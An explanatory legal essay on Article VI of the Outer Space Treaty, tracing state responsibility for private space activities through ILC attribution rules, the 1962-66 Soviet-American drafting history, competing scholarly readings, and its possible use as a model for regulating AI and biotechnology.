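# State responsibility for private space activities under the Outer Space Treaty, and its use as a model for AI and biotechnology

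## Article VI and the ordinary rule on private conduct

The Outer Space Treaty is the founding agreement of international space law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened it for signature on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, in *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), counted 116 parties at the start of 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the treaty, *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, records that Latvia joined in May 2025 and Malaysia in October, which brings the total to 118, including all the major spacefaring nations.

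Most of the treaty consists of broad principles. States may not claim territory in space, may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. Four articles settle who answers for what happens there:

- Article VI makes states internationally responsible for national space activities, private ones included, and requires them to authorize and supervise the private ones.
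- Article VII makes a state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site liable for damage the object does to another party.
- Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control over a space object with the state that registered it.
- Article IX obliges states to avoid harmful contamination, and to consult other states before an activity that could seriously interfere with theirs.

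In most fields, a government is not responsible to other governments for a company's conduct merely because the company operates from its territory. Article VI is unusual because governments accepted more responsibility than this for private activities in space. Some people now propose similar clauses for biotechnology and for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How much such a clause would change depends on what Article VI adds to the ordinary law.

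### The text of Article VI

Article VI is a single paragraph of 129 words. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in Canada, analyzes it sentence by sentence in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025).

Under the first sentence of Article VI, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether those activities are carried out by government agencies or "non-governmental entities". A non-governmental entity is any private actor, such as a company, university or individual. The same sentence makes states responsible for "assuring" that national activities conform to the treaty. The second sentence requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under the last sentence, when an international organization such as the European Space Agency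 operates in space, it shares responsibility for compliance with those of its member states that are parties to the treaty, so governments cannot escape their duties by acting through a joint body.

For private companies, then, the article places four demands on a state, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Bearing responsibility* means that other states may hold the government to account after a national activity breaks an international rule.

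*Assuring conformity* is a forward-looking duty. The government must ensure that missions follow the treaty's rules, whoever flies them. *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, a McGill University commentary by the space lawyer Stefan-Michael Wedenig, quotes Manfred Lachs, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who described the purpose as ensuring that any space activity is lawful, "no matter by whom conducted".

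*Authorization* means that a private mission needs a government's permission. The treaty does not prescribe a form, and states mostly use licences.

*Continuing supervision* lasts as long as the activity does. A government that licenses a satellite and then does not monitor it has met the duty to authorize but not the duty to supervise.

A state can fail at one of these duties without failing at the others. If it lets a company fly without permission, it breaks the treaty even if the mission is otherwise lawful. A state can also license and monitor a company carefully, and the company may still do something the treaty forbids.

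Governments describe their space agencies and statutes in the terms of Article VI. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, in April 2026, Malaysia's delegate presented the country's space law, fully in force since January 2025, as a framework for authorization and continuing supervision. South Africa's delegate reported that the country had re-established its licensing authority that year, and linked this to Article VI.

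The treaty does not define two of Article VI's key phrases. "National activities" determines which activities a state is responsible for, and "the appropriate State Party" determines which state must authorize and supervise private activities. The word "national" appears only in the article's first sentence, and Nelson wonders whether the drafters meant anything by that or were careless. "National activities" may also cover some work done on Earth. Wedenig argues that writing AI software specifically for spacecraft is a national activity in outer space, because the work is directed at space even though it is done on Earth. If so, the programmers' home state would have to authorize and supervise them. This is one lawyer's argument about software made for space, and it does not extend the treaty to AI in general.

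### The ordinary rule

The general law on these questions comes largely from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that works to codify international law. Courts and governments rely heavily on its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) as a statement of customary law, the law that binds states through their general practice, although the articles are not a treaty.

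The Commission uses the term "primary rules" for rules that set out what states must or must not do, such as a ban on a weapon or a duty to protect an embassy. The articles contain the secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what follows. State responsibility, in this sense, means the legal consequences for a state of breaching an international obligation, including duties to stop the wrongful conduct and to make reparation for the injury.

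Article 2 sets two conditions. International law must attribute an act or a failure to act to the state, and that conduct must breach an obligation the state owes. The Commission declined to add a general requirement of damage. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law and does not enact it is in breach, even if no other party can show a loss. There is also no general requirement of bad intent. Damage and intent are relevant only if the primary rule makes them so.

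Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. A state can act only through people, so the law needs a rule for deciding whose conduct counts as the state's. The Commission explains that international law does not make a state answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, because responsibility should attach to the state as an organization and people who act on their own account should be treated as doing so. The conduct of ministries, courts, police forces and local councils is therefore the state's conduct, while that of private persons, including companies, normally is not.

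There are exceptions, and these matter most for companies:

- *Delegated public authority* (Article 5). A firm exercises governmental power that the law has handed to it, as when a private contractor runs a prison.
- *Instruction, direction or control* (Article 8). A private group carries out an operation on a government's orders or under its control.
- *Later adoption* (Article 11). A government takes private conduct, once it has happened, and makes it its own.

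Two further exceptions cover insurrectional movements and people who exercise public functions when the official authorities are absent. Outside these categories, a state is not responsible for private conduct as such. An ordinary operating licence fits none of them, because a government that permits a factory to open has not ordered it to do anything or given it any public power.

The Commission allows one exception. A state can accept wider responsibility through "a specific undertaking or guarantee", which then displaces the general rule. On the usual reading, Article VI is such an undertaking. According to Wedenig, this means that once an activity counts as a national activity in outer space, nobody needs to ask separately whether the company was acting on the state's behalf. A minority of scholars deny that Article VI goes so far.

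### Due diligence

Under the ordinary rule, states still have duties concerning private conduct. Many primary rules oblige a state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm or a breach, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence. A state can meet this duty even if the harm occurs. If the state falls short, it is responsible for its own omission, but the private act is not attributed to it.

The ordinary rule on private conduct predates the Outer Space Treaty. In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the Greek-Albanian border. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible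 for mines in its waters without establishing who had laid them, because Albania knew of the mines, or must have known, and did not warn other states.

The seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979 illustrates both due diligence and attribution. The militants who stormed the building were not then acting for Iran, but the Court held Iran responsible for the "inaction" of authorities who had failed to protect the embassy. When Iran's leaders later endorsed the occupation and kept it going, the militants' conduct became Iran's own act.

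### Responsibility and liability

English-speaking space lawyers distinguish responsibility from liability. In space law, liability is a state's duty to compensate for damage caused by a space object, whether or not the state broke any rule. The Commission makes the same distinction in general terms. A state may owe compensation for a lawful act, such as taking private property for a public purpose, and this falls outside the law of state responsibility unless the state refuses to pay.

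Article VII, as reprinted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, makes a state liable if it launched the object, procured the launch, or supplied the territory or facility. Responsibility under Article VI depends on whose national activity it is, so liability and responsibility can fall on different governments. If a company from one country buys a launch from another, the country that hosted the launch can owe compensation for damage caused by a satellite whose operation is another country's national activity.

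Some of the confusion arises because Spanish uses *responsabilidad* for both responsibility and liability. In the English transcript of the April 2026 session, Chile's delegate describes Article VI as imposing international "liability". Article VI makes states answer for breaches, even breaches that cause no damage, but a reader who took "liability" literally would conclude that it is about paying for accidents.

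### A factory and a satellite

Suppose a privately owned chemical plant releases waste into a river and kills fish in the country downstream. Customary law requires a state to use due diligence to keep activities on its territory from causing significant harm to its neighbours. But the plant's conduct is not attributed to the upstream state, so the downstream state can prove that the waste came from the plant and still lose its claim. It must also prove that upstream officials knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take the measures reasonably expected of them. The evidence would be missing permits, skipped inspections and ignored complaints, and much of it would be in the upstream government's own files. If that government had sound rules and enforced them, and a plant manager released the waste anyway, the claim would probably fail. The people who lost their catch may still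 be able to sue the company in domestic courts.

Suppose a company puts a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon into orbit. This is unlikely, but it is a useful example because Article IV of the treaty bans it outright, so there is no need to decide how much harm is too much. The ban binds states, and the company cannot breach it because it is not a party to the treaty. On the usual reading, however, Article VI makes a state responsible for the company's conduct as if it were the state's own. A state that complains has to prove that the weapon is on the satellite and that the satellite is part of the accused state's national activities. It does not have to prove damage, or that any official knew about the weapon or was careless, and the accused state cannot defend itself by showing that it licensed the company properly.

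The accuser's task is harder on the minority reading. The accuser would have to show either that the company was acting for the government under the ordinary rules of attribution, or that the government had failed to authorize or supervise the company properly. The satellite case would then be much more like the factory case, except that the accuser would not need to argue from general custom that the duty to authorize and supervise exists, because it is written in a treaty.

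If the satellite instead carries nothing unlawful but falls on a farm abroad, the farmer's government can claim under Article VII without relying on Article VI. It must identify a state that launched the satellite, procured the launch or provided the launch site, and show that the satellite caused the damage. It need not show that anyone broke a rule, although a later convention requires fault for some collisions in space.

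### The commercial share of launches

When the treaty opened for signature, governments carried out most space activity, and private operators were a side issue. Nelson reported in November 2025 that commercial providers now account for 70% of launches worldwide. That share is an imperfect measure of how much activity in orbit is private, because commercial rockets carry many government satellites. Total launches rose from roughly 240 in 2024 to more than 310 in 2025. Nelson also cites a Canadian government policy brief in which non-state actors lead over 70% of all space activities. On either measure, the treaty's provision for private companies now covers a large part of what people do in space.

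Applying the model to another technology would mean a treaty with a clause like Article VI, making governments responsible to one another for what their private developers do in that field and requiring them to authorize and supervise those developers. On the usual reading of Article VI, a government would be responsible when its developer broke the rules, even if it had supervised that developer carefully. The treaty would also need agreed limits on the technology itself. Much of Article VI's force comes from the bans and duties in the rest of the Outer Space Treaty, and without similar rules, other states could hold a government to little beyond its duty to license and supervise.

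## How the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on private space activity

Article VI grew out of a disagreement over private companies in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed to ban them, while the United States wanted to allow them. The two governments settled the question in a non-binding declaration in 1963, and three years later they used almost the same wording in the treaty.

### The Soviet draft of 1962

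On 6 June 1962 the Soviet delegation submitted a draft declaration of principles to the Legal Sub-Committee of the UN space committee. No other state had yet done so, according to the Moscow law professor Kolosov in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997). Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space* reprints the version that went to the full committee in September. Paragraph 7 reserved space activities of any kind "solely and exclusively" to states.

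The Soviet demands in the same draft went beyond companies. It would also have banned spy satellites and the use of space for war propaganda, and required prior agreement for anything a country did that might hinder others' peaceful use of space. This last requirement was an early form of the treaty's duty to consult.

The space lawyer von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, attributes the ban on companies to communist ideology. The Soviet Union opposed private business in most of the economy, and especially in a field as strategically important as space. The draft itself gives no reasons for the ban, but nothing in the record contradicts this explanation.

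Britain and the United States answered with their own drafts in December 1962. The British text gave states equal rights in space "for themselves and for their nationals". The American text, which Christol also reprints, did not mention companies, but it provided that a state would bear international responsibility for a launch from its territory or with its "assistance or permission".

The word "permission" implies that someone other than the government is acting, so the clause would have covered at least some private launches. A year before the compromise, the United States was therefore already offering to take responsibility for launches that it had only permitted. The offer was much narrower than Article VI. It covered the launch and any damage on Earth or in the air, but not what a satellite did in orbit, and it included no duty to authorize or supervise anyone.

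### Telstar and Comsat

The American interest in private activity was practical as well as ideological. On 10 July 1962, five weeks after the Soviet delegation submitted its draft, NASA launched Telstar 1, a communications satellite that the telephone company AT&T had built and paid for. On 31 August President Kennedy signed a law authorizing the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a company with private shareholders that would develop a commercial satellite network. A states-only rule would have forced the government to take over both ventures or give them up.

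Neither AT&T nor Comsat was free enterprise in the ordinary sense. AT&T needed a government rocket to reach orbit, and von der Dunk describes Comsat as part of a "government-driven monopoly system". He finds that even the United States did not expect independent entrepreneurs to go into space soon, but wanted the law to leave the possibility open.

The Soviet proposal came before both the launch and the law, so it was not a response to either, but AT&T's plans were already public.

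### Paragraph 5 of the 1963 Declaration

The Soviet position had barely changed by the following spring. A revised draft of 16 April 1963 still reserved space activities to states, though it shortened "solely and exclusively" to "solely". It added that when states acted together through an international organization, each was responsible for complying with the declaration. Article VI ends with a version of that sentence.

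That summer, State Department officials Cleveland and Meeker proposed approaching Moscow privately. In *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, a memorandum to the Secretary of State, Cleveland and Meeker (1963) argued that the talks on a nuclear test ban and the Soviet quarrel with China had improved the chances of a deal. They also worried that the Austrian chairman of the space committee, who had begun his own talks with the Soviets, might suggest compromises that did not suit the United States if it held back. The Secretary approved their proposal.

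In *The exclusive making of space law*, the legal historian van Eijk (2025) uses diplomatic archives to reconstruct what followed. American and Soviet delegates negotiated the declaration in secret. In November they agreed to oppose amendments from others, including any from a "publicity-seeking neutral". In December the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told the General Assembly's First Committee that the text was the product of "public debate on a floodlit stage".

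The General Assembly adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles on 13 December 1963. Paragraph 5 replaced the proposed ban on private activity, and it matches Article VI almost word for word, including the term "non-governmental entities". The most significant difference is that paragraph 5 gave the duty to authorize and supervise to "the State concerned", while Article VI gives it to "the appropriate State Party".

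In the usual account, the Soviet Union dropped its proposed ban on private space activity in return for state responsibility. Von der Dunk gives this version, and The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) calls the result a "clever compromise". The account fits the order of the drafts, since a rule about who answers for companies would have had no purpose if only states could operate in space.

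The drafts show that one clause was replaced by another, but not who wrote paragraph 5 or what either side received in return. The two governments' accounts differ. Kolosov credits a second Soviet attempt at a compromise text, while the editors who published the memorandum by Cleveland and Meeker note that parts of the American paper went into the Declaration. Neither Kolosov nor the editors say which side supplied the paragraph on private activity.

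The two sides may not have struck a separate bargain over companies. Kolosov lists three Soviet proposals that the Declaration left out: the states-only rule, the ban on spy satellites and the ban on propaganda. The propaganda point did survive in the preamble, which applied an earlier UN resolution to space. Van Eijk found that protecting military intelligence satellites was among Washington's top-secret aims in space policy. The negotiators could have bargained over all three proposals together, with private activity among the points that were easier to concede.

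### The treaty drafts of 1966

The Declaration was not binding, and the General Assembly had recommended eventually turning its principles into a treaty. In mid-June 1966 both powers submitted drafts. The American delegation had been telling its closest allies that it had no draft treaty. According to a cable that van Eijk quotes, it then rushed to release one so that the Soviet text would not become public first.

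The American draft dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies and contained nothing like Article VI. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space and largely repeated paragraph 5, which allowed companies to operate in space, although the Soviet Union had earlier tried to exclude them.

Dembling and Arons (1967), two NASA lawyers who followed the negotiations, report in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* that the American delegate "readily acceded" to the Soviet text and asked for one change (quoted in Jack Wright Nelson's Völkerrechtsblog article). The Americans wanted to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities", because "corporate" did not describe the range of private actors well enough. The Soviet delegate agreed, and debate on the first two sentences of Article VI ended.

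The one amendment that the United States requested restored the 1963 wording in English and widened the range of people for whom governments would have to answer. A body corporate is an organization with its own legal personality, so the Soviet phrase might have left out an individual or an informal group.

Delegates argued more over the last sentence of Article VI, on international organizations, than over the sentences on private companies, which passed almost without comment. United Nations records show that several states wanted to be sure that joint programmes would have the treaty's benefits as well as its duties. The record of another meeting shows that the delegation defending the Soviet draft refused any addition to the draft's Article VI on the subject. The lack of debate about private companies may be one reason why the treaty does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate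 State Party".

### What each side gained and gave up

The Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private space activity. In return, it could hold a government to account for anything a company did in space, without having to deal with the company itself. Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov set out this view in *International Space Law*, a Soviet monograph that Nelson quotes in the Völkerrechtsblog article. If a country's social system permits private companies to operate in space, they write, "that is its internal affair". They wanted states to cooperate with other states and not with "private businessmen", so international responsibility rested entirely with the state, whoever owned the satellite.

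The book is good evidence of how Soviet lawyers understood the finished treaty, but weaker evidence of what the negotiators were thinking in 1963, because Zhukov and Kolosov were explaining a text that already existed.

The United States secured the legality of private space activity without having to change its own economic system. In return, it accepted a duty to license and supervise that activity, and an exception to the ordinary rule that states are not responsible for private conduct. Some later writers see this as a Soviet victory. Nelson, drawing on the space lawyer Charles Stotler, writes that the treaty turned every American private venture into "a de facto government activity" for purposes of international responsibility.

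The United States probably gave up little by promising to authorize and supervise private space activity, because it was already doing most of what the promise required. In its own draft of December 1962, it had volunteered to accept responsibility for launches it permitted. It was also setting up Comsat under close public control, and it owned the rockets that any American company would need.

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia dropped the Soviet objection to private business. Kolosov notes that Russia legalized private commercial space activity in August 1993, which meant it had to authorize and supervise Russian companies.

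### The other members of the committee

The space committee had 28 members by the end of 1961 and worked by consensus, so in principle any of them could have blocked the clause. But Van Eijk argues that newly independent states had little real chance to shape the text, and the evidence for this is strong.

Three African countries, Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone, joined the UN space committee in December 1961. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Eighth Meeting* (1966), from 26 July, lists 24 delegations as present, but not these three or Albania. Van Eijk found only two speeches by Chad in the first decade of space lawmaking. Meetings moved between New York and Geneva, sometimes at a few weeks' notice, which made them hard for a small foreign service to attend. In 1962 a single Chadian ambassador covered Washington, a committee of the General Assembly, the space committee and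 both of its sub-committees.

States that attended could sometimes change a few words. At the July meeting, Japan asked the drafters to protect all of outer space from contamination, not only celestial bodies, and the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, agreed. Japan also wanted states to notify the UN Secretary-General before risky experiments. Morozov refused because the Soviet Union did not want the Secretary-General to have any part in applying the treaty.

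India was the most persistent critic among the non-aligned countries, pressing for complete demilitarization of space and binding rules against contamination. In July 1966 its delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a full draft treaty, but van Eijk reports that the Lebanese delegate persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of upsetting cooperation between the two powers. The draft has never surfaced, so nobody knows how it would have treated private companies.

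The wider UN membership saw the final text too late to change it. *The New York Times* published the treaty on 9 December 1966, four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy. The First Committee received it on 15 December and approved it the next day.

None of the archival findings concerns the wording of Article VI. They show that two governments controlled the drafting as a whole, but not that other countries wanted a different rule on companies and failed to get it. India's known objections were about weapons and pollution.

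### Why a bargain was possible

The United States and the Soviet Union could settle the text between them. When the treaty opened for signature, France was the only other country that had launched satellites on its own rockets. If the two powers agreed, there was no other country with a large space programme to hold out for better terms. This is the best documented of the conditions, because the archives record the two delegations agreeing to keep out other delegations' amendments.

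There was also hardly any private industry to object. In December 1963, commercial space activity consisted of little more than AT&T's experimental satellites and Comsat, which had not yet launched anything. Von der Dunk regards states as the only realistic actors of the period, because the costs and risks were so high and the expected uses were largely military or scientific. A rule on companies was probably easier to accept when it affected almost none of them, but this is an inference, since no negotiator in these records gives it as a reason for agreeing.

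The German space lawyer Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel suggested in 1987 that the Outer Space Treaty won such wide acceptance partly because governments were not yet very aware of the political, military and economic interests involved. Van Eijk, who quotes him, considers this explanation far too naive. In 1962 the State Department instructed its delegates to spend longer on a technical report to leave less time for legal questions. This suggests that the US government knew its interests and did not want them debated.

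Van Eijk is persuasive about military interests, where the secrecy was greatest, but Böckstiegel may be closer to right about commercial ones. Both governments cared a great deal about spy satellites and nuclear weapons in orbit. There is much less evidence that either thought for long about what being responsible for a large private space industry would involve.

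## Whether a private act counts as the state's own act

The delegates who approved Article VI in 1966 barely discussed its first sentence, and lawyers now read that sentence in three ways. Most hold that a company's conduct in space counts as its state's own conduct. A few hold that the conduct remains private and that the state must only authorize and supervise it. Others hold that the conduct remains private but that the state must take reasonable care that its companies follow the treaty. The disagreement matters most when a state has supervised a company carefully and the company breaks the rules anyway.

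### Cheng's case for attribution

Bin Cheng, a professor of air and space law at the University of London, contributed most to the argument for attribution. Speaking on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, he called Article VI's rule a "revolutionary principle" because it makes states directly responsible for national space activities, whoever carries them out (Cheng 1997, *The 1967 Space Treaty*).

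Cheng based one of his arguments on the two parts of Article VI, which makes states responsible "for national activities in outer space" and also "for assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. According to Stotler's *Interpretation as Creation* (2025), Cheng observed that many treaties oblige states to ensure that private persons comply. Such clauses normally create only a duty of due diligence. If the drafters had wanted only diligence, the second part would have been enough. Cheng concluded that the first part must make the state responsible for the activities themselves.

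Cheng read "national activities" broadly enough to include purely private ones. On his reading, the phrase covers roughly every space activity that a state has legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim to jurisdiction. He reasoned that the article would be "superfluous" if the phrase covered only state activities, including those that a company carries out under a government's direction, because general international law already attributes both to the state. Stotler suggests that Cheng was relying on a traditional rule of interpretation, that every part of a text should be given effect.

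The argument that a narrower reading would make Article VI redundant is weaker than the argument from the word "and", because treaties often repeat existing law. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space, and Cheng himself described it in 1997 as a reminder of rules that applied anyway. Article VI could also be a reminder, but that would be odd, because the clause replaced a Soviet proposal to ban all private space activity, and restating the ordinary rule would have given the Soviet Union very little in exchange.

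In the Canadian master's thesis *Democracy's Final Frontier*, McDonald (2025) finds further support for attribution in the drafting history. The British draft of 1962 did not attribute private conduct to states, but the negotiators chose wording that linked private activity to state responsibility. McDonald adds that even with attribution, a complaining state must still prove a breach of an international obligation.

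Cheng was unsure how far a state's responsibility for its companies went. He took it to cover their compliance with the treaty and, through Article III, with the rest of international law. He asked his audience, without giving an answer, whether it also covered compliance with domestic law and even with contracts. If it did, one government could complain to another because a satellite operator had not paid a supplier.

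### The narrow reading

In 2010, Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat who has led his country's delegation to the Legal Subcommittee of the UN space committee, published the most thorough attack on Cheng's view. He complained that writers on Article VI rarely said which method of interpretation they used. He used the method in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement that sets out how to interpret treaties. Under its Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 lets an interpreter consult negotiating records, but only as a supplement.

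Stotler sets out the steps of the argument. Schmeichel finds that the ordinary meaning of "national activities" is "activities of the nation". For context, he notes that Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of space, which he takes to mean appropriation by states. Article IX refers separately to activities planned by a state and by its "nationals", so the drafters used "nationals" when they meant private persons. As for the treaty's purpose, he argues that a treaty of basic principles is an unlikely place for a dramatic departure from general law. Finally, he points out that the delegates said little about the sentence, which would be surprising if they had thought they were taking on a radical new burden.

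Schmeichel concludes that the general rules of attribution apply in space as they do elsewhere. For example, a company's mission is a national activity if the company is acting on the government's instructions, but not merely because the government has licensed it.

The argument from silence is weak, because the delegates of 1966 were reusing a paragraph that the two powers had settled in 1963. Stotler notes that Schmeichel leaves out the records of that earlier dispute. The text also makes Schmeichel's reading difficult. Article VI makes states responsible for national activities "whether such activities are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". Schmeichel has to take "non-governmental entities" here to mean only private bodies whose conduct is already attributable to the state, although the same term plainly covers all private actors in the next sentence,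 which requires authorization and supervision.

In 2025, Steven Bartz extended Schmeichel's argument to the rest of Article VI. According to Nelson's Völkerrechtsblog article, Bartz relies on the fact that "national" appears only in the first sentence of Article VI. That sentence requires states to assure that "national activities" conform to the treaty, while the second requires them to authorize and supervise the "activities of non-governmental entities". Bartz infers that the two duties are independent, so a government must authorize and supervise a private mission but need not ensure that the mission conforms to the treaty.

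Nelson points out that this opens a loophole, because a purely private mission might not have to follow any of the treaty's rules. Since most space activity is now commercial, the treaty would then bind only a shrinking minority of missions, mainly military and scientific ones.

Bartz expects governments to regulate their companies anyway, because the governments would still be liable for damage. But liability gives a government a reason to prevent accidents, and much of what the treaty forbids is deliberate. For example, a company that tested a weapon on an empty plain on the Moon might cause no damage for which anyone could claim compensation.

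### The due diligence reading

Capurso (2024), in *Private Space Activities*, a doctoral thesis from Luiss University in Rome, argues that a private company's acts are not attributed to the state, but that the state must still assure that they conform to the treaty. On this reading, "national activities" in Article VI include private missions. The article's opening words establish in general terms that states are responsible for these missions, and the rest of the article specifies what that responsibility consists of. A state answers directly for its space agency, because the agency is part of the state. For a company, the state must assure conformity through authorization and supervision.

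Capurso also uses Cheng's argument from superfluity to support the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a state were responsible for everything its companies did, requiring it to authorize and supervise them would be pointless, since it would be responsible with or without a licence. This is not convincing. Licensing helps to prevent breaches, while attribution determines who is responsible for those that occur. A law can require an employer both to train employees and to pay for their negligence without making either requirement pointless.

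The history partly supports Capurso, who writes that none of the early proposals mentioned a special regime of responsibility. The delegates debated whether companies could operate in space and, if so, how to make them obey the law. But Capurso does not discuss the American draft of December 1962, in which the United States offered to answer for launches it had merely permitted. That offer went beyond the ordinary rule on private conduct.

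Capurso's practical argument is that states have a reason to build good licensing systems if they can escape responsibility by proving their diligence, but little reason to invest in them if they are responsible regardless. McDonald, by contrast, expects states to work harder to prevent breaches if they have to answer for them. McDonald's argument is better, because careful inspection reduces the number of breaches and so benefits the government under either rule.

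A state must take more care over more hazardous activities. Capurso draws this standard from the International Law Commission's work on cross-border harm, which measures a state's conduct against what one would expect of "a good Government". The Commission expects more of rich states with well-developed institutions than of poor ones. Each government may design its own licensing system, but other states can compare it with what spacefaring countries generally do. Diligence also includes punishing companies that break the rules.

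Capurso's best example is Swarm Technologies, an American company that wanted to launch very small satellites. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the radio frequencies American satellites use, refused permission because the satellites would be hard to track. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket. The Commission fined the company $900,000 and imposed a compliance plan. Capurso thinks the United States met its duty, and notes that no government complained in the UN space committee about its conduct. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence, because it was never clear that the satellites had breached the treaty.

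McDonald, who favours attribution, also thinks the United States would not have been responsible, because international law does not hold a state responsible for what it could not possibly have prevented. But under the general rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its soldiers and officials even when they disobey orders. If companies' conduct counted as the state's own, the same should apply to them. McDonald's concession therefore brings the attribution reading much closer to due diligence.

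Lawyers also disagree about the word "assuring" in Article VI. Some take it to create an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by taking all reasonable steps. Others, McDonald reports, see an obligation of result, under which a state breaches Article VI whenever one of its companies breaks the treaty, even if the company's act does not count as the state's own. To defend the due diligence reading, lawyers must therefore both rebut Cheng and show that "assuring" means less than guaranteeing. Capurso uses the law of the sea to argue the second point.

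### Sponsoring a company on the seabed

Companies need a state sponsor to mine the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Article 139 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states "the responsibility to ensure" that seabed activities conform to the convention's rules, whether states, state enterprises or private persons carry them out.

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on what this requires. As Capurso recounts, the tribunal held that a sponsoring state must "deploy adequate means" and "exercise best possible efforts" to get the company to comply, but does not have to succeed in every case. If the company breaks the rules, the state is liable only if it failed in its own duty of diligence.

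Capurso argues that Article VI should have the same meaning as Article 139, the seabed clause, since the wording is almost identical and both the seabed and outer space lie beyond any state's jurisdiction. But Article 139 corresponds only to the second half of Article VI's first sentence and lacks the statement that states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities". Capurso treats the difference as a matter of clearer drafting. On Cheng's argument the difference is decisive, because that statement adds to the familiar duty of diligence, which is all the seabed clause creates.

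The opinion is therefore good evidence that "assuring" means best efforts, but it does not explain what the extra limb is for. States that want a new treaty to make them answer only for their own lack of diligence could copy the wording of Article 139 and avoid the argument over Article VI.

### What states have done

How states apply a treaty is also evidence of what it means, and Cheng's supporters rely heavily on this evidence. Cheng pointed to Article 14 of the Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Article 14 repeats the first sentence of Article VI for activities on the Moon, and then refers to non-governmental entities under a state's "jurisdiction". Stotler thinks states may have been interpreting Article VI when they adopted this text.

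In *Scoping National Space Law* (2019), von der Dunk asks which private activities a state is responsible for and must therefore authorize and supervise. His evidence, as Stotler summarizes it, includes General Assembly resolution 68/74 of 2013, whose recommendations on national space laws treat nearly all space activities under a state's jurisdiction as ones the state should authorize and supervise. National laws are similarly broad. New Zealand requires permits for some launches and payloads overseas, and Canada's law on remote sensing satellites may apply to Canadians anywhere in the world.

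This practice is evidence against Schmeichel's definition of "national activities". If the phrase meant only the state's own activities, it would be strange for governments to use it for commercial missions in laws meant to carry out Article VI. The practice is much weaker evidence for Cheng's view over Capurso's. The Moon Agreement uses "jurisdiction" in a sentence about authority and supervision, and the resolution and the national laws also deal with whom to license, so a government that believed it owed only due diligence would pass the same laws.

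Better evidence would be a case in which a company breached the treaty despite careful government licensing and supervision, and the government then accepted or denied responsibility. None of these writers reports one. The closest evidence in Stotler's article is a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, suggested that concerns about authorization, supervision and potential responsibility were holding up approval of new kinds of private mission. The speech shows that American officials took Article VI seriously, but not which reading they held.

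### Stotler's view that the rules do not decide

Schmeichel follows the order of the Vienna Convention more closely than Cheng does, but Stotler argues that this does not settle the matter. Richard Gardiner, a scholar of treaty interpretation, describes the convention's rules as guidance on what to emphasize, and they do not exclude older principles, such as the one that no word in a treaty should be read as superfluous. Cheng was therefore entitled to rely on that principle and on the dispute between the two powers. Stotler concludes that Cheng and Schmeichel both appear to be correct, although they contradict each other, and that choosing between them involves a policy judgment.

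That may be too even-handed. Schmeichel's reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "non-governmental entities", and most state practice is against it. Stotler is more persuasive on the choice between attribution and due diligence, where the same words and records support respectable arguments on both sides.

Stotler sees policy advantages in a close legal link between a state and its companies, which may make space activities safer. The main worries are about the influence companies gain over the law and about war. SpaceX's Starlink satellites have provided communications for Ukraine's armed forces. If SpaceX's conduct counts as that of the United States, it becomes harder to apply the law of neutrality, which governs states that stay out of a conflict. Stotler calls this idea highly speculative, but considers it one reason to reconsider Schmeichel's approach.

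### A secret weapons test on the Moon

Suppose a government licenses a company to survey minerals on the Moon. Government officials inspect the lander before launch, check the company's reports during the mission and find nothing wrong. But the company has hidden a small weapon on board and test-fires it on the Moon's surface. Another state detects the test and complains. Article IV of the treaty forbids weapons tests on celestial bodies.

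The readings differ on whether the company's government has breached the treaty. The company itself has not breached it on any reading, because it is not a party. It has presumably broken the terms of its licence, and its government can prosecute or fine it.

If Cheng is right, the government has breached Article IV, as if its own armed forces had fired the weapon. The other state must prove that the test took place and that the mission was one of the accused state's national activities. Good inspections are no defence. The government might try McDonald's argument that prevention was impossible, but it would have to explain why its inspectors could not have found a device that was on the lander when they examined it. If it loses, it must ensure that the tests stop, and it must make reparation, which might be a formal apology if the test did no damage.

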